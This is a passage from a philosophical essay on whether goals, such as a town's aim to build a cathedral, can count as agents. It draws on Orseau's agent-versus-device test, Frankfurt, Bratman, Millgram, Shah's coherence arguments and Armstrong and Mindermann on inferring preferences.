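Orseau and colleagues place the thermostat on a "knife edge" because its mechanical description, "if it is too cold, start heating", and its agent description, "keep the temperature close to the setting", are about equally simple. They contrast it with the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network can play at a high level without searching through future moves. A mechanical description of it would be a huge list of numbers, but the agent description, "it wants to win", takes only a few words. A system can therefore fit the agent description very well without looking ahead.

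They tested the method on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device description predicts each move from the previous move and whatever is directly in front of the triangle. The agent description assumes that the triangle is heading for one of the balloons and makes occasional mistakes. Orseau and colleagues reported their results as logarithms, which give these approximate odds:

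| What the triangle did | Better description | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Went straight to a balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The odds of agency are higher for the clumsy route than for the direct one, because the balloon at the end of the clumsy route was hard to reach and this outweighed the wasted steps. A triangle that followed the walls was classified as a device, although it could also have been described as wanting to avoid them.

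Suppose a carter with a load of stone comes to eight forks and each time takes the road that leads to the cathedral. If he is trying to get there, we might expect him to choose correctly at each fork with probability 0.9. A device that turns at random would do so with probability 0.5. The probability of all eight turns is 0.9⁸, or about 0.43, under the agent description and 0.5⁸, or about 0.0039, under the device description. If the two descriptions started out equally likely, the odds are now about 110 to 1 in favour of the agent description, which is a probability of about 99%.

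An observer who initially thought the device a thousand times more likely than the agent would now give the agent a probability of only about 10%. The result also depends on which devices we consider. Perhaps the carter is asleep and his oxen follow the deepest ruts, which happen to lead to the cathedral. If this description also gives each turn a probability of 0.9, it predicts the turns exactly as well as the agent description. The 99% comes from comparing an agent only with a random device. To find out whether the carter is steering, we would need to watch him at a fork where the deepest ruts lead to a broken bridge.

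### What a goal would have to predict

We can add a description in which the cathedral goal is the agent and the carter is its instrument. This description also gives each turn a probability of 0.9, because the goal makes no turns apart from the carter's. The odds between the two descriptions therefore stay the same, however many forks he reaches. The new description is longer, since it still has to include the carter and what he knows about the roads.

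The two descriptions can make different predictions only when the goal changes carriers. Orseau and colleagues consider the reverse, where one carrier changes goals. In one of their tests, the triangle seems to head for the magenta balloon but turns towards the green one before reaching it. They allow for this by giving the agent a probability of 1/(*t* + 1) of switching goals at step *t*. The agent description then easily beats the device description, but it would have lost if the triangle could have only one goal. To test whether goals are agents, we would need a similar model of one goal with a series of carriers.

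Suppose we have records of 20 occasions on which a bishop chose a cathedral's new master mason from four candidates. Historians have since worked out which candidate would have served the project best, using evidence the bishop did not have. If his choices were unrelated to that evidence, we would expect him to have appointed the best candidate about a quarter of the time. Someone who thinks that the goal finds suitable carriers might expect him to have done so half the time. If he appointed the best candidate on 10 of the 20 occasions, the odds would be about 18 to 1 in favour of the second prediction. If he did so on only 5, they would be about 14 to 1 against it.

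Odds of 18 to 1 would show that something was matching good masons to cathedrals but, as with the preachers who moved indoors, they would not show what was doing it. A model in which the goal did the matching would have to predict the appointments better than one in which the bishop took advice from other masons, or one in which the best candidates worked harder to get the job. The records would also have to include unfinished cathedrals, since bad appointments that ended a project might otherwise be missing.

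Records of this kind might also support the weaker conclusion that a goal is a real pattern by Dennett's definition. Knowing that a town wanted a cathedral rather than a barn could help us predict whom it would hire over the next century, even if we knew little about the people involved. But a pattern across many carriers need not be an agent, just as the growth ratio of the spire goal described its spread without any search.

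### Doubts about agency as a kind

Some sceptics think it is a mistake to look for a fact about which things are agents. A *natural kind* is a category that reflects how the world is, rather than one people construct to suit their interests. Beard, in *Agency is not a natural kind*, treats agency as a useful construct, like money or weeds. Beard compares it to personal identity in Derek Parfit's account, on which "the same person" is a convenient summary of other facts and can break down in unusual cases. Beard worries that if we treat agents as a fundamentally different type of thing, we may start to assume that a real agent maximises a single measure of value and that humans are merely imperfect examples.

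One commenter replied that agency is a natural kind by the philosopher W. V. Quine's standard because it is a useful scientific concept. Another argued that evolution makes agency a natural concept, especially for organisms that can move, sense and manipulate things. Beard agreed that "natural kind" is probably not a natural kind either, so part of the disagreement is about that term. Walden (2018), in *Nature, agency, and the nature of agency*, suggests that agency, like art, is an "essentially contested kind", which means people can keep disagreeing about what it is without the word being meaningless.

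Beard would replace the question of whether a system is an agent with more specific ones, such as whether it maintains a boundary, models itself and processes information. The content of the cathedral goal does none of these things, so Beard's view does not make it easier for a goal to be an agent.

Other sceptics deny that we can measure agency. Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, treat agency as something that people attribute to one another in social situations, and quote the anthropologist Laura Ahearn's statement that "agency is not a quantity that can be measured". They describe research in which some people who talked to a chatbot regarded it as an agent and others did not. The 99% for the carter is compatible with Ahearn's statement because it is a degree of confidence in a description, not an amount of agency.

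Timaite and Castelle also worry that companies may find it easier to avoid responsibility for what their AI systems do if they call those systems agents. People could shift blame onto a goal in the same way. If scaffolding collapses and kills two men, the bishop may prefer to say that the cathedral demanded sacrifices. This risk is a good reason to study how people attribute agency, but it doesn't make every attribution equally accurate. A whole town might believe that the cathedral chooses its masons and still be unable to predict who will get the job.

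### Why a description works

Realists reply that if a description keeps making good predictions, something must explain its success. Suppose someone moves a magnet under a table so that a steel ball avoids the holes and always ends up beside a coin. We could predict the ball's movements well by saying that it wants the coin, but these predictions would fail once she stopped moving the magnet. The ball's behaviour is a real pattern, and her planning explains it.

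According to Dennett, the philosopher Jerry Fodor holds that beliefs are real only if the pattern we see in behaviour is also present, more clearly, in structures in the brain. Dennett responds by making the picture of black bars in two ways. In one version, a program prints perfect bars and adds random specks. In the other, it starts with blurred bands of dots, repeatedly picks a small window and gives every dot in it the majority colour, until sharp edges gradually appear. Tidy behaviour therefore doesn't prove an equally tidy structure behind it. Still, some process produced each picture, so a realist can accept Dennett's point and continue to demand an explanation of the pattern.

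This demand matters most in unfamiliar situations. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a LessWrong post, claims that there is no observer-independent fact about whether a system is an agent. One commenter, thinking of AI systems, objected that predictions that succeed in familiar situations give us no reason to expect success in very different ones unless we know why they worked. The post's author replied that we can require a description to work in new situations too, but agreed that this takes further assumptions about how the system works inside.

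*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) describes a method that examines a system's internal states rather than comparing how well different descriptions predict its behavior. A POMDP is a mathematical model of a decision problem in which the decision-maker cannot observe everything that matters. The method is to check whether the system's internal states can be interpreted as beliefs about what it cannot observe, and whether, given those beliefs, it acts in the best way for a given goal. An observer still has to propose the problem and the goal, but the physical system may not fit them.

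The same demand applies to the claim that the cathedral goal finds good masons. Suppose the claim predicts appointments well because the cathedral's clergy write to other towns and inspect each candidate's work. If the clergy stop doing this, the predictions should get worse, even though the goal has not changed. If the predictions stayed just as good, something else would have to explain their success.

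## Does agency require awareness and will?

The clergy who inspected other towns' masons noticed things, and a bishop who went on paying after a flood was sticking to a goal. Abilities like these could be what separates an agent from a thing that merely has effects. But "awareness" can mean anything from a sensor's reading to the feeling of toothache, and "will" can mean anything from persistence to the power to disown one's own desires. To judge whether an agent needs awareness or will, we have to ask how much of each.

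### Grades of awareness

A system *registers* a signal when some state inside it varies with conditions around it and its behaviour depends on that state. A thermostat registers the temperature of the room, but a heater on a time switch doesn't, because it comes on at six every morning however warm the room is.

*Modelling the situation* requires internal states that represent how things are and can guide behaviour when no signal is coming in. A woman uses such states when she crosses a dark kitchen to where she believes the kettle is, even if her husband has moved it. A thermostat with a dead sensor has no such states to guide it. Some small animals seem to have them. Robert Jackson and Fiona Cross, who study spider cognition, have reported that certain jumping spiders can take a detour to prey they can no longer see.

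To *model itself*, a system must represent its own states and their likely effects. Cheever, the drinker in Ainslie's account of rival motives, meets this requirement when he predicts at breakfast that he will want whisky in the afternoon. A simple satellite navigator can mark the car's position on a map, but it does not represent its own route-finding and could not predict where that would go wrong.

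*Having experience* means that there is something it is like to be the system. A person with toothache has experience and a smoke alarm presumably doesn't, although nobody has a test that could prove it. A newborn baby can presumably feel pain without much of a self-model, so experience is not just the next step up from modelling oneself. Not every action needs experience, since a driver thinking about dinner may brake for a red light and remember nothing of it afterwards.

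### Grades of will

The lowest grade is *persistence*, which means staying on course despite disturbances, much as Babcock and McShea understood it. Millgram (2019), in *Bounded Agency*, contrasts kicking a ball across a car park towards his car with walking there. A gust may blow the ball off course, or children may pick it up. The walker compensates for the wind, goes round the children and catches the eye of a distracted driver. In Millgram's view, an agent also has to withstand reasons to change course. A friend of his has sensibly decided to keep some time free of work, but there is always an injured colleague who needs cover or a hard drive that has crashed. If she gave way to every such reason, she would have no free time left.

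The AI researcher Nate Soares calls this sort of persistence wanting "in the behaviourist sense", because it concerns only what a system does. He argues that it comes with the ability to carry out long, difficult tasks. Someone running a series of biological experiments cannot plan every step beforehand, because every possible result would need its own branch. Something has to look at each result as it arrives and find a new way to the target.

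Persistence can be narrow. A chess program steers towards checkmate whatever its opponent plays, but does nothing to stop the opponent from tipping over the board. Critics of Soares also point out that someone could carry out a long project by asking an adviser, at every step, which action would now do most for X, even though the adviser would answer just as well about Y tomorrow. Soares can reply that the adviser and the questioner together keep reorienting towards X. That seems right, but then we have to decide which system we are talking about before we ask whether it persists.

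*Commitment* to a plan means settling a question about the future and treating it as settled. For example, a mason decides in March to vault the choir the following summer. *Rational Planning Agency* explains that such a plan requires the planner to work out how to carry it out, and rules out options that conflict with it. The mason now has to find timber for the supports, and he turns down summer work in another town because he cannot do both. *Précis of Michael E. Bratman, Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* adds that such plans are partial, since people have limited resources for planning, so he can leave the choice of timber merchant until May. A dog that follows whatever smells best at the moment has made no commitment, even if it gets past several fences to reach a bone.

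Bratman holds that it is rational for people to resist reconsidering their prior intentions. They have little time to think and need to coordinate with others, so a mason who reconsidered his plan for a vault every morning would get little done, and his carpenters would never know what to prepare. Often a mason keeps to his plan out of habit, without deciding not to reconsider it. Bratman judges such habits largely by their consequences, but with restrictions meant to prevent "rule-worship", which is sticking to a rule even when one can see that breaking it would be better. For example, a mason who discovers that the piers are cracked should reconsider his plan.

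The most demanding grade is *choosing which of one's desires to act on*. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, Frankfurt (1971) uses "will" for the desire that actually moves someone to act. This may differ from what the person intends, since someone who firmly intends to work may drink instead. People also have desires about their desires. Frankfurt imagines a physician who wants to feel an addict's craving so that he can understand his patients, but does not want the craving to make him take the drug. A *second-order volition* is Frankfurt's term for wanting a particular desire to be one's will.

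Frankfurt's main example is a pair of drug addicts with the same physical condition. One hates his addiction and struggles against it, but always loses. He wants his desire to abstain to win, so he has a second-order volition and passes. The other is a *wanton*. He may also have desires both to take the drug and to abstain, and may reason cleverly about how to get it, but he does not care which desire wins. Passing therefore requires a preference about which desire wins but not control over the result, since both men take the drug every time.

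The grades of will require different amounts of awareness. Persistence needs little more than registering a signal and responding to it. Frankfurt's grade needs a self-model, because one can hardly disown a desire without some idea that one has it. In later lectures, Frankfurt (2005) describes how we get from one to the other. Once we notice what we are feeling, we can approve or disapprove of it, and want to remain the sort of person we see ourselves to be or to become different. He thinks this inner division makes it harder to act with untroubled spontaneity.

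### The goal and the mason

The mason meets the criteria for every grade of agency. The case for calling the goal of building the cathedral an agent is much weaker, though it is slightly stronger for the goal state than for the goal content.

| Grade | Goal content | Goal state in the mason | Mason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registering a signal | Fails | Passes weakly, at best | Passes |
| Modelling the situation | Fails | Fails | Passes |
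| Modelling oneself | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Having experience | Fails | Presumably fails | Passes |
| Persisting through obstacles | Fails | Doubtful | Passes |
| Committing to a plan | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Choosing among desires | Fails | Fails | Passes |

Floods and deaths affect whether the world meets the goal content, but they do not change the content, so it cannot register them. The content also fails the other grades, which require a response or activity, or at least something that can have a feeling.

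The goal state can change. If the mason hears that the money has run out, his intention to build the tower may weaken, and he may pack his tools. In a thin sense, the intention has then registered the news, but the mason heard it with his ears and understood it because he knows what stone costs. Part of a goal state's function is to stay the same through most of what is going on while other parts of the system respond. The thermostat's sensor follows the temperature of the room while its setting stays at 20 °C. A setting that followed the room down to 17 °C would be useless, because there would be no error to correct.

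Something similar is true of commitment. The mason's intention to vault the choir resists reconsideration. On Bratman's account, this resistance often comes from a habit of the mason's, though it could look like the intention defending itself. The same habit protects his plan to visit his sister at Easter. He might be unusually stubborn about the vault alone, perhaps because he has boasted about it to other masons. But his pride would explain that well enough, and it would presumably make him just as stubborn about a bridge he had boasted about.

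### Why a goal cannot give itself up

Frankfurt's account of persons yields an argument against treating a goal as a person. A second-order volition requires a desire and a preference about whether that desire should lead to action. Suppose the mason wants to finish the tower and also wants to go home to his sick wife. He can want his concern for his wife to win, and be ashamed that the tower keeps him. His desire to finish the tower has no such preference. It may be stronger or weaker than his desire to go home, but it has no second desire to weigh itself against. Frankfurt says that a wanton has "no identity apart from his first-order desires" and so can neither win nor lose the struggle between them. A single desire lacks even that identity, because it has no collection of desires.

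The desire also cannot give itself up. When the mason abandons the tower, he is still there afterwards, with his debts, his memories and his wife to look after. If his desire for the tower abandoned the tower, the desire would no longer exist. It can fade or end, but that is different from giving something up, which requires an agent that remains afterwards.

One objection is that a desire might refer to itself. A monk may want to serve God and want this very desire to move him. If we count that as a single attitude, it endorses its own effectiveness. But Frankfurt's concept of a person covers beings for whom the freedom of their will can be a problem, and he says it excludes any superhuman beings "whose wills are necessarily free". A desire that endorsed itself automatically would have a similar defect, since it could never oppose its own effectiveness. The monk himself may come to regret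 his vow and want the desire not to move him, even if he goes on keeping the vow.

Another objection is that a goal with competing parts could be described as weighing one part of itself against another. The bishop wants a cathedral that is both very tall and ready within twenty years, and when money is short he has to sacrifice height or speed. But the conflict is just that the town cannot afford both, and someone who knows the price of stone has to discover this and decide what to do.

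The argument therefore seems right, but it doesn't settle whether goals are agents. Frankfurt calls wantons agents, and they include very young children and all non-human animals that have desires. By his standard, a creature that fails this grade is not a person, but it may still act. Agency also doesn't seem to require the ability to give up every end. A mother who could not stop caring about her son, whatever he did, would still be acting when she cooked his dinner. Someone who believes that goals are agents can concede the whole argument and say that a goal is a wanton with exactly one desire. We need the lower grades to answer that.

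### Lasting through many carriers

Persistence looks like the grade of agency a goal is most likely to reach, because some goals outlast everyone who holds them. The goal of building the cathedral survives the first master mason and several of his successors. If an agent is something that stays on course despite accidents, this persistence supports calling the goal an agent.

An obstacle could have stopped the pursuit of the goal but not the goal's content, so the content's survival is not evidence of agency. A pursuit can survive an obstacle in two ways.

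Suppose that instead of walking to the car, Millgram kicks 50 balls towards it, one after another, each with a 10% chance of arriving. The probability that at least one arrives is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 99.5%, even though no ball adjusts to the wind and Millgram doesn't change his kick after a miss. This is persistence by *replacement*, whereas walking to the car is persistence by *correction*, because the walker's route depends on what is in his way.

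Attempts to square the circle are a historical case of replacement. For many centuries, people tried to construct a square with the same area as a given circle, using only a ruler and compass. In 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that pi is transcendental, which makes the construction impossible, but some amateurs kept trying. No organisation kept the project going. The goal lasted because the problem is easy to state and looks easy to solve, so new people kept taking it up. Each of them corrected his own attempts, but when one died, the others could continue without doing anything about it.

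The cathedral is a better case, because when a master mason dies, people look for a replacement. That is correction, so by Soares's definition something here wants a cathedral. But his definition applies to whatever does the reorienting, which here is the whole cathedral project, just as it was the questioner and the adviser together in the case of X. The goal's persistence from one carrier to the next is therefore evidence that the project is an agent, not that the goal is.

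Many goals do not even protect themselves within one carrier. In the discussion of Soares's argument, one commenter compared human wants to a business that makes apple pies only while they are profitable. The commenter's own wish to get outdoors every day lasted as long as it was rewarding and did not shield itself from change. Another commenter replied that such wants are only means to more durable ends, such as money or status. That may be right, but a wish for money could equally well be stable because people keep needing to buy things.

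Agents can also outlast their goals. Millgram describes a politician who stays committed to serving his party and constituents by regularly changing his goals, and even his principles. Millgram calls what the politician carries out a *mission*. A goal, in his terms, sets a finish line, but the politician never finishes serving his constituents. If Millgram is right, the same agent can persist because it drops its goals, which would be hard to understand if the goals were what persisted.

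### Doing something and having an effect

One reason to require some awareness or will for agency is that the verb "to do" is loose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a person who coughs, sneezes, blushes or thrashes about in a seizure does something in a minimal sense, but is usually passive. As *Mind and Reality Lecture 12* explains, Frankfurt thought the central problem about action was to say how what an agent does differs from what merely happens to him. Without awareness or will, it is hard to see what the difference could be. Any goal that had effects would then count as an agent, but a flood that brought down scaffolding would also count, as much as a carpenter who dismantled it.

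This is a good argument for setting some requirement for agency, but Frankfurt's favourite example, a spider, suggests that the requirement should be low. A spider walking across a table controls the movements of its legs. If a boy ties strings to the legs and pulls, they may move in just the same way, but the spider is no longer walking. The difference between doing something and merely undergoing it therefore applies to the spider, which apparently doesn't make long-term plans or reflect on its own desires. Lampert (2021) quotes Frankfurt's remark that humans are "far from being unique" in behaving purposively.

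Those who think that intention is what makes something an action can ask, as the lecture does, whether we are sure that spiders have no intentions. This is a fair question, since some jumping spiders take detours. But if spiders do have intentions, having one cannot require much reflection. Whether or not they have intentions, spiders are a counterexample to any theory that reserves action for creatures with second-order volitions.

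*Self-Movement and Natural Normativity* gives a more general reason to start with the lower grades of will. It argues that exercising higher rational capacities presupposes a more basic power to initiate and control one's own bodily behaviour. Bratman and Velleman add more sophisticated states to the standard theory, on which mental states cause actions. These additions will not help unless the theory already explains how a movement caused by a state inside an agent can be something that the *whole agent* does. Frankfurt's unwilling addict, for example, meets the test for the highest grade of will, yet he says that the force moving him to take the drug is not his own. A spider crossing a table has a much simpler will, but there is no comparable reason to doubt that it is walking.

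### Bacteria and insects

Fermín Fulda, a philosopher of biology, argued in 2017 that bacteria are agents even though they lack cognition. He thinks that people who assume agency requires cognition must either call a bacterium a mere automaton, which underrates how well it adapts, or credit it with a mind, which overrates its abilities. *Escherichia coli* swims in a fairly straight line, tumbles into a random new direction and swims again, and it tumbles less often when the food around it is increasing. This behaviour is flexible and useful, but it lacks the open-ended responsiveness of an animal that can think about food.

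Fulda avoids the choice by rejecting the assumption. He takes agency to be the capacity to respond to *affordances*, the opportunities and dangers that an environment offers a particular organism. This capacity depends on how the organism behaves as a whole, so we can establish that an organism has it without first finding representations inside. It also comes in degrees, so bacteria can be agents without being the kind of agents that people are.

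If responsiveness is enough to make bacteria agents, it is hard to exclude some things that are not alive. *What is a Minimal Model of Cognition?* discusses "active materials", which are non-living but can propel themselves, follow gradients, avoid obstacles and coordinate in groups. They register signals and show some persistence. The paper considers whether they might serve as simple models of cognition. On Robert Batterman and Collin Rice's account, a minimal model explains its target's behaviour only if the two belong to the same *universality class*. Roughly, they must share the few features that produce the behaviour, so similar movements would not be enough. Fulda could likewise argue that moving like a bacterium is not enough for agency, since a bacterium needs food, whereas it is unclear what an oil droplet gains by reaching the top of a gradient. That reply is plausible, but it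 relies on something like the normativity condition of Barandiaran and colleagues as well as on responsiveness.

Don Ross gives a different argument against the human standard. Philosophers from Aristotle to Kant took a competent adult pursuing goals over a lifetime as their model of an agent. In *Why people are atypical agents*, Ross (2002) argues that simple goal-directed systems governed by feedback, such as insects, make a better model. On his view, people are agents only "by extension", as countries and corporations are.

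Economics helps explain why one might say this. According to Ross's *The Economic Agent* (2012), early neoclassical economists pictured a human being who ranked goods by the sensations they gave him. Later economists removed the human features, until an agent was just a reference point to which one ascribes a *utility function*, a consistent ranking of outcomes. To be consistent, an agent that gives up y and something else, z, to get x must never give up x and z to get y. Cheever breaks this rule when he throws away a bottle of whisky in the morning to have a productive evening, then gives up the productive evening in the afternoon and pays for another bottle. An insect whose preferences never change would fit the definition better than he does. Cheever fits it only as the series of agents that Ainslie's account suggests, a bit like a country whose governments reverse each other's policies.

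Changing which agents we treat as typical does not settle what counts as an agent. If ornithologists took the sparrow as the typical bird, penguins would still be birds, and we would still need an argument to exclude bats. Ross's description of the typical agent seems to fit a thermostat about as well as an ant. But his argument does remove a reason for requiring reflection, since a feature of unusual agents is a poor requirement for agents in general.

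This very thin theory is less help to someone who thinks that goals are agents. We can write down a utility function for the cathedral goal that ranks every outcome with the finished cathedral above every outcome without it. But the consistency rule is about what an agent pays and what it gets in return, and the bishop, not the goal, pays for the stone. The ranking describes his choices, or the town's, and even in this theory a ranking is different from the thing whose choices it describes.

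Bratman's grade is also too demanding as a general requirement, if Millgram is right that what supports agency depends on the surroundings. Planning works well where other people's plans are fairly stable and one has some money in reserve. Someone who lives in a failed state, or who would be ruined by any small unexpected expense, may achieve more by responding each day to how things are going. This approach has its own weakness, since a person who does more of whatever feels good can become an addict. Millgram concludes that there is no ideal design for an agent against which to judge all the others. If agency required plans, a man who stopped planning when his government collapsed would no longer be an agent, even if he could still find food for his children.

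### Which grades separate the views

Self-modelling and second-order volition hardly affect the dispute about goals. Dawkins and Dennett do not claim that memes reflect on themselves, and Barandiaran and colleagues count a bacterium as an agent although it does not reflect on itself either. Self-modelling and second-order volition matter more in deciding whom to blame. Lampert points out that even if moral responsibility requires the capacity to act, it doesn't follow that everything with that capacity is morally responsible.

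The two views do differ on whether a pattern can have experience. If Levin is right that consciousness is the view from a space of patterns into the physical world, some patterns pass the test of awareness. His critics would deny this, and nobody can test it at present because neither side has an instrument that could detect experience in a pattern without a body.

Commitment is important for theories in which motives make treaties, because a party to a treaty has to keep it even when a better offer appears. Cheever's fondness for whisky is unlikely to be capable of this, as was the mason's love of geometry.

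The sides disagree mainly about the other three grades. The feedback account requires registering and correction, and the belief-desire account also requires something like a model of the situation. Those who hold that agency depends on the describer can add that persistence changes with the boundary one draws, as it did for the adviser. Those who think goals are agents need not worry about Frankfurt's addicts, but they do have to explain how the cathedral goal could register that the mason was dead without the bishop or someone else registering it first.

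## Does agency require a goal with bounded content?

The tests of awareness and will apply to a goal's carrier, while the bounded-content test applies to the goal itself. "Bounded" can mean *determinate* or *limited in scope*. Content is determinate if some outcomes would count as failure, and limited in scope if it concerns only a particular region of space, stretch of time or subject. "The room is at 20 °C this evening" is both. "Nobody anywhere ever catches malaria again" is determinate, because a single infection would count as failure, but it has no limit in space or time. "This room is however it is tonight" is limited to one room and one night, but no outcome would count as failure.

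Both accounts of agency require a goal's content to be determinate. On the feedback account, a thermostat set to "any temperature" would never have an error to correct. A mason who wanted only that the site be in some state or other would serve his goal as well by going to sleep as by lifting a stone. But the content doesn't have to be precise. The goal of building a cathedral is determinate enough because an empty field clearly doesn't meet it, even though people may disagree about whether a cathedral without its spire is finished.

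### How a rock maximises utility

It can be hard to say when a goal rules something out, because one can write down a goal that rules out almost everything and still fits any behaviour.

Economists and AI researchers often describe an agent with a consistent goal as one that *maximises expected utility*, meaning it takes the option with the highest average score, weighted by probability. *Coherence arguments* support this description by showing that an agent that breaks certain rules of consistent choice will sometimes do worse than it could have. Rohin Shah replies in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) that a system can maximise expected utility without being goal-directed in any ordinary sense. His examples are a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always chooses the action that starts with the letter "A", and an agent that follows a randomly generated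 policy.

Shah uses a simple construction, which others had used before him. Let *h* be everything that has happened so far and *a* an action. Then define

U(h, a) = 1 if the system would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The system gets 1 at every step, and any other way of behaving gets less. If a carter passes eight forks in the road, the function we construct from his turns gives him 8 points, the maximum, wherever he ends up. A commenter on *On expected utility, part 1* applies the same reasoning to a rock, which is "rationally pursuing a preference to just sit there". If someone kicks the rock down a hill, the function gives it 1 for rolling, because it rolls after a history that includes a kick.

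Even Cheever, who poured away a bottle of whisky in the morning and bought another in the afternoon, can be consistent if his preferences are about whole histories. Having a bottle after pouring one away is a different outcome from having kept the first, and he may like that sequence best.

The rock's utility function is precise, giving the highest value to one course of events and a lower value to every other. But we have to know what the rock will do before we can write down what it supposedly wants, so the function can't help us predict anything, and the rock can never fail by this standard. The determinacy requirement therefore has to be stricter than it first appears. The system must be able to produce some of the outcomes that count as failure, and we must be able to state the standard without first knowing what the system does.

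*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's argument as "technically sound" but argues that it overlooks a connection between coherence and goals. It suggests asking whether maximising some utility function is the best explanation of the behaviour, much as Orseau and colleagues compared agents with devices. This rules out the rock, because a little physics explains its behaviour much better than a list of everything it does in every possible history. The test works less well for systems that make mistakes.

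### Three readings of Cheever

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is a family of methods for inferring what people want from what they do. Most of these methods assume that people choose well apart from random slips. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what we could infer without that assumption. They describe a person by a *reward function*, which scores each action in each situation, and a *planner*, which turns those scores into behaviour and contains all the person's reasoning and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour. To make the observer's task as easy as possible, they assume the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation.

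Let R be a reward function that gives 1 to each thing Cheever does, such as pouring away the whisky in the morning and buying more in the afternoon, and 0 to each alternative. Three very different descriptions then fit his behaviour perfectly:

| Planner | Reward for what he does | Reward for anything else | How often he fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect: takes the highest reward | 1 (R) | 0 | Never |
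| Perfectly perverse: takes the lowest reward | −1 (−R) | 0 | Every time |
| Rule-follower: ignores rewards | 0 | 0 | Never, because nothing counts as failure |

The ordinary description, that Cheever wants a productive evening but his resolve weakens in the afternoon, also fits his behavior. Any goal fits if we choose the planner to suit it. For example, Cheever could want above all to build a cathedral, but have a planner that makes him buy whisky regardless of his goal.

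Choosing the simplest description would probably not select the ordinary one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Every description that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour. The three in the table contain little else, since each can be constructed from the behaviour with a line or two of code, so they are close to the shortest possible. The ordinary description is probably longer, because it must also say how strong each bias is in each situation. For example, in one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann offer the claim that the ordinary description is longer as a conjecture, with mostly qualitative arguments for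 it, and the whole result assumes a reasonable choice of programming language.

We also cannot use simplicity to choose between a description and its opposite. If a planner and a reward function fit someone's behaviour, we can reverse both and get the same behaviour from a program that is only slightly longer or shorter. Someone who wants to help Cheever would then have no way to choose between taking away his whisky and buying him more. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, for any policy the helper follows, some reward function fits the observations and makes that policy at least half as damaging as the worst possible mistake.

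People do help one another, and they often agree about what someone wants and when he is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, that they did not get from observation alone. The comparison of agents with devices relied on two such assumptions, that the triangle's only possible goals were four balloons and that it usually headed towards one of them.

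### What narrows the choice

Three further requirements eliminate some of the unwanted descriptions. One is that a goal should predict what a system does in new circumstances. In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, Shah compares two programs that play noughts and crosses identically. One works out the best move from the rules, and the other looks up each position in a table. If the rules change so that a player who gets three in a row loses, the first program still plays perfectly, but the second keeps making what are now terrible moves. Only the first seems to have been trying to win. We could say that the second was trying to follow its table, but that goal is like the rock's, and it gives us no way to predict what the program would do with a different table.

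A commenter on Shah's post pointed out that making the table may have involved goal-directed behaviour. Shah agreed that some goal determines which moves are wanted, but said the goal need not be inside the program. Similarly, the executor can carry out a dead person's wishes because someone wrote them down.

Changing the rules doesn't get rid of reversed descriptions. Under both sets of rules, a program whose goal is to lose but which always picks the worst move for losing will play the same moves as a program whose goal is to win and which always picks the best move for winning.

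The *possibility of error* does more to exclude the descriptions in the table. Cheever never fails under two of them and always fails under the other, whereas most people think he sometimes gets the evening he wanted and sometimes doesn't. The thermostat with the faulty sensor is similar. If its goal is whatever temperature it maintains, it is a perfect 18 °C thermostat and there is nothing to repair. To say it has a fault, we need another standard, such as the number on the dial or what the tenant wants.

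Even so, if we reverse the ordinary description of Cheever, we get a man who wants to waste his evenings and sometimes fails because he works by mistake, so he makes errors too. To reject this description, we have to assume that people's choices tend to promote their goals more than they frustrate them. Hardly anyone would give up this modest assumption, but it is still normative.

The remaining requirement, *internal encoding*, is that the behaviour depends on a goal state inside the system. The rock has no such state. We can test a candidate state by changing it and seeing whether the behaviour changes, as when we turn a thermostat's dial. But this requirement does not eliminate every reversal either. A programmer can write a chess program to store a score for each position and choose the highest, or to store a penalty and choose the lowest. The program plays the same chess both ways, and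 it would be odd to conclude that one version wants to win and the other wants to suffer penalties and always fails.

It is also unclear whether a goal state has to be a distinct part of the agent. Shah thinks many people are goal-directed even though their brains contain no ready-made goal to consult when choosing actions. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) finds problems with both mechanistic and behavioural definitions. Both kinds model the agent as one node in a network of variables, and the paper argues that successfully modelling a system this way shows only how well the model fits it. The paper proposes that researchers also study how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations. They would still have to decide which simulated behaviour counts as goal-directed.

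Together, the requirements leave far fewer candidates, and some of those that remain may differ only in their wording. It therefore seems reasonable to require that any goal an agent pursues be one it could fail to achieve. This requirement excludes the rock, but a bacterium easily meets it. The goal also doesn't have to be one that can be completed. Millgram's politician can fail his constituents even though he never finishes serving them.

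### How far a goal can reach

Limited scope is harder to defend as a requirement for agency. The best-developed idea about scope is Levin's cognitive light cone, named after the region of space and time that light from an event could reach. In *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”*, Levin (2019) defines it as the boundary in space and time of the events that a system can measure, model and try to affect. He thinks this boundary defines a self and lets us compare very different kinds of agent. A thermostat's boundary contains one room at the present moment, while the boundary of a mason planning next summer's vault contains a quarry several miles away and weather months off.

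Levin proposes that large light cones evolved from small ones. A single cell works to bring its current conditions closer to the best ones for its life. When cells join in electrical networks, they can share information, and the network can correct errors that no single cell could detect, such as a missing head. He suggests that further steps of this kind led to memory, prediction and eventually complex minds. The light cone could be a useful measure even if this hypothesis about evolution turned out to be wrong.

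The light cone belongs to the carrier, and a goal's content can extend well beyond it. A nurse who wants malaria to end everywhere can count the cases in her own district, and perhaps model next year's, but she can't detect an infection in a village where nobody has been tested. Her goal is still determinate, because an infection in that village would mean the goal was unmet, whether or not she ever knew about the infection.

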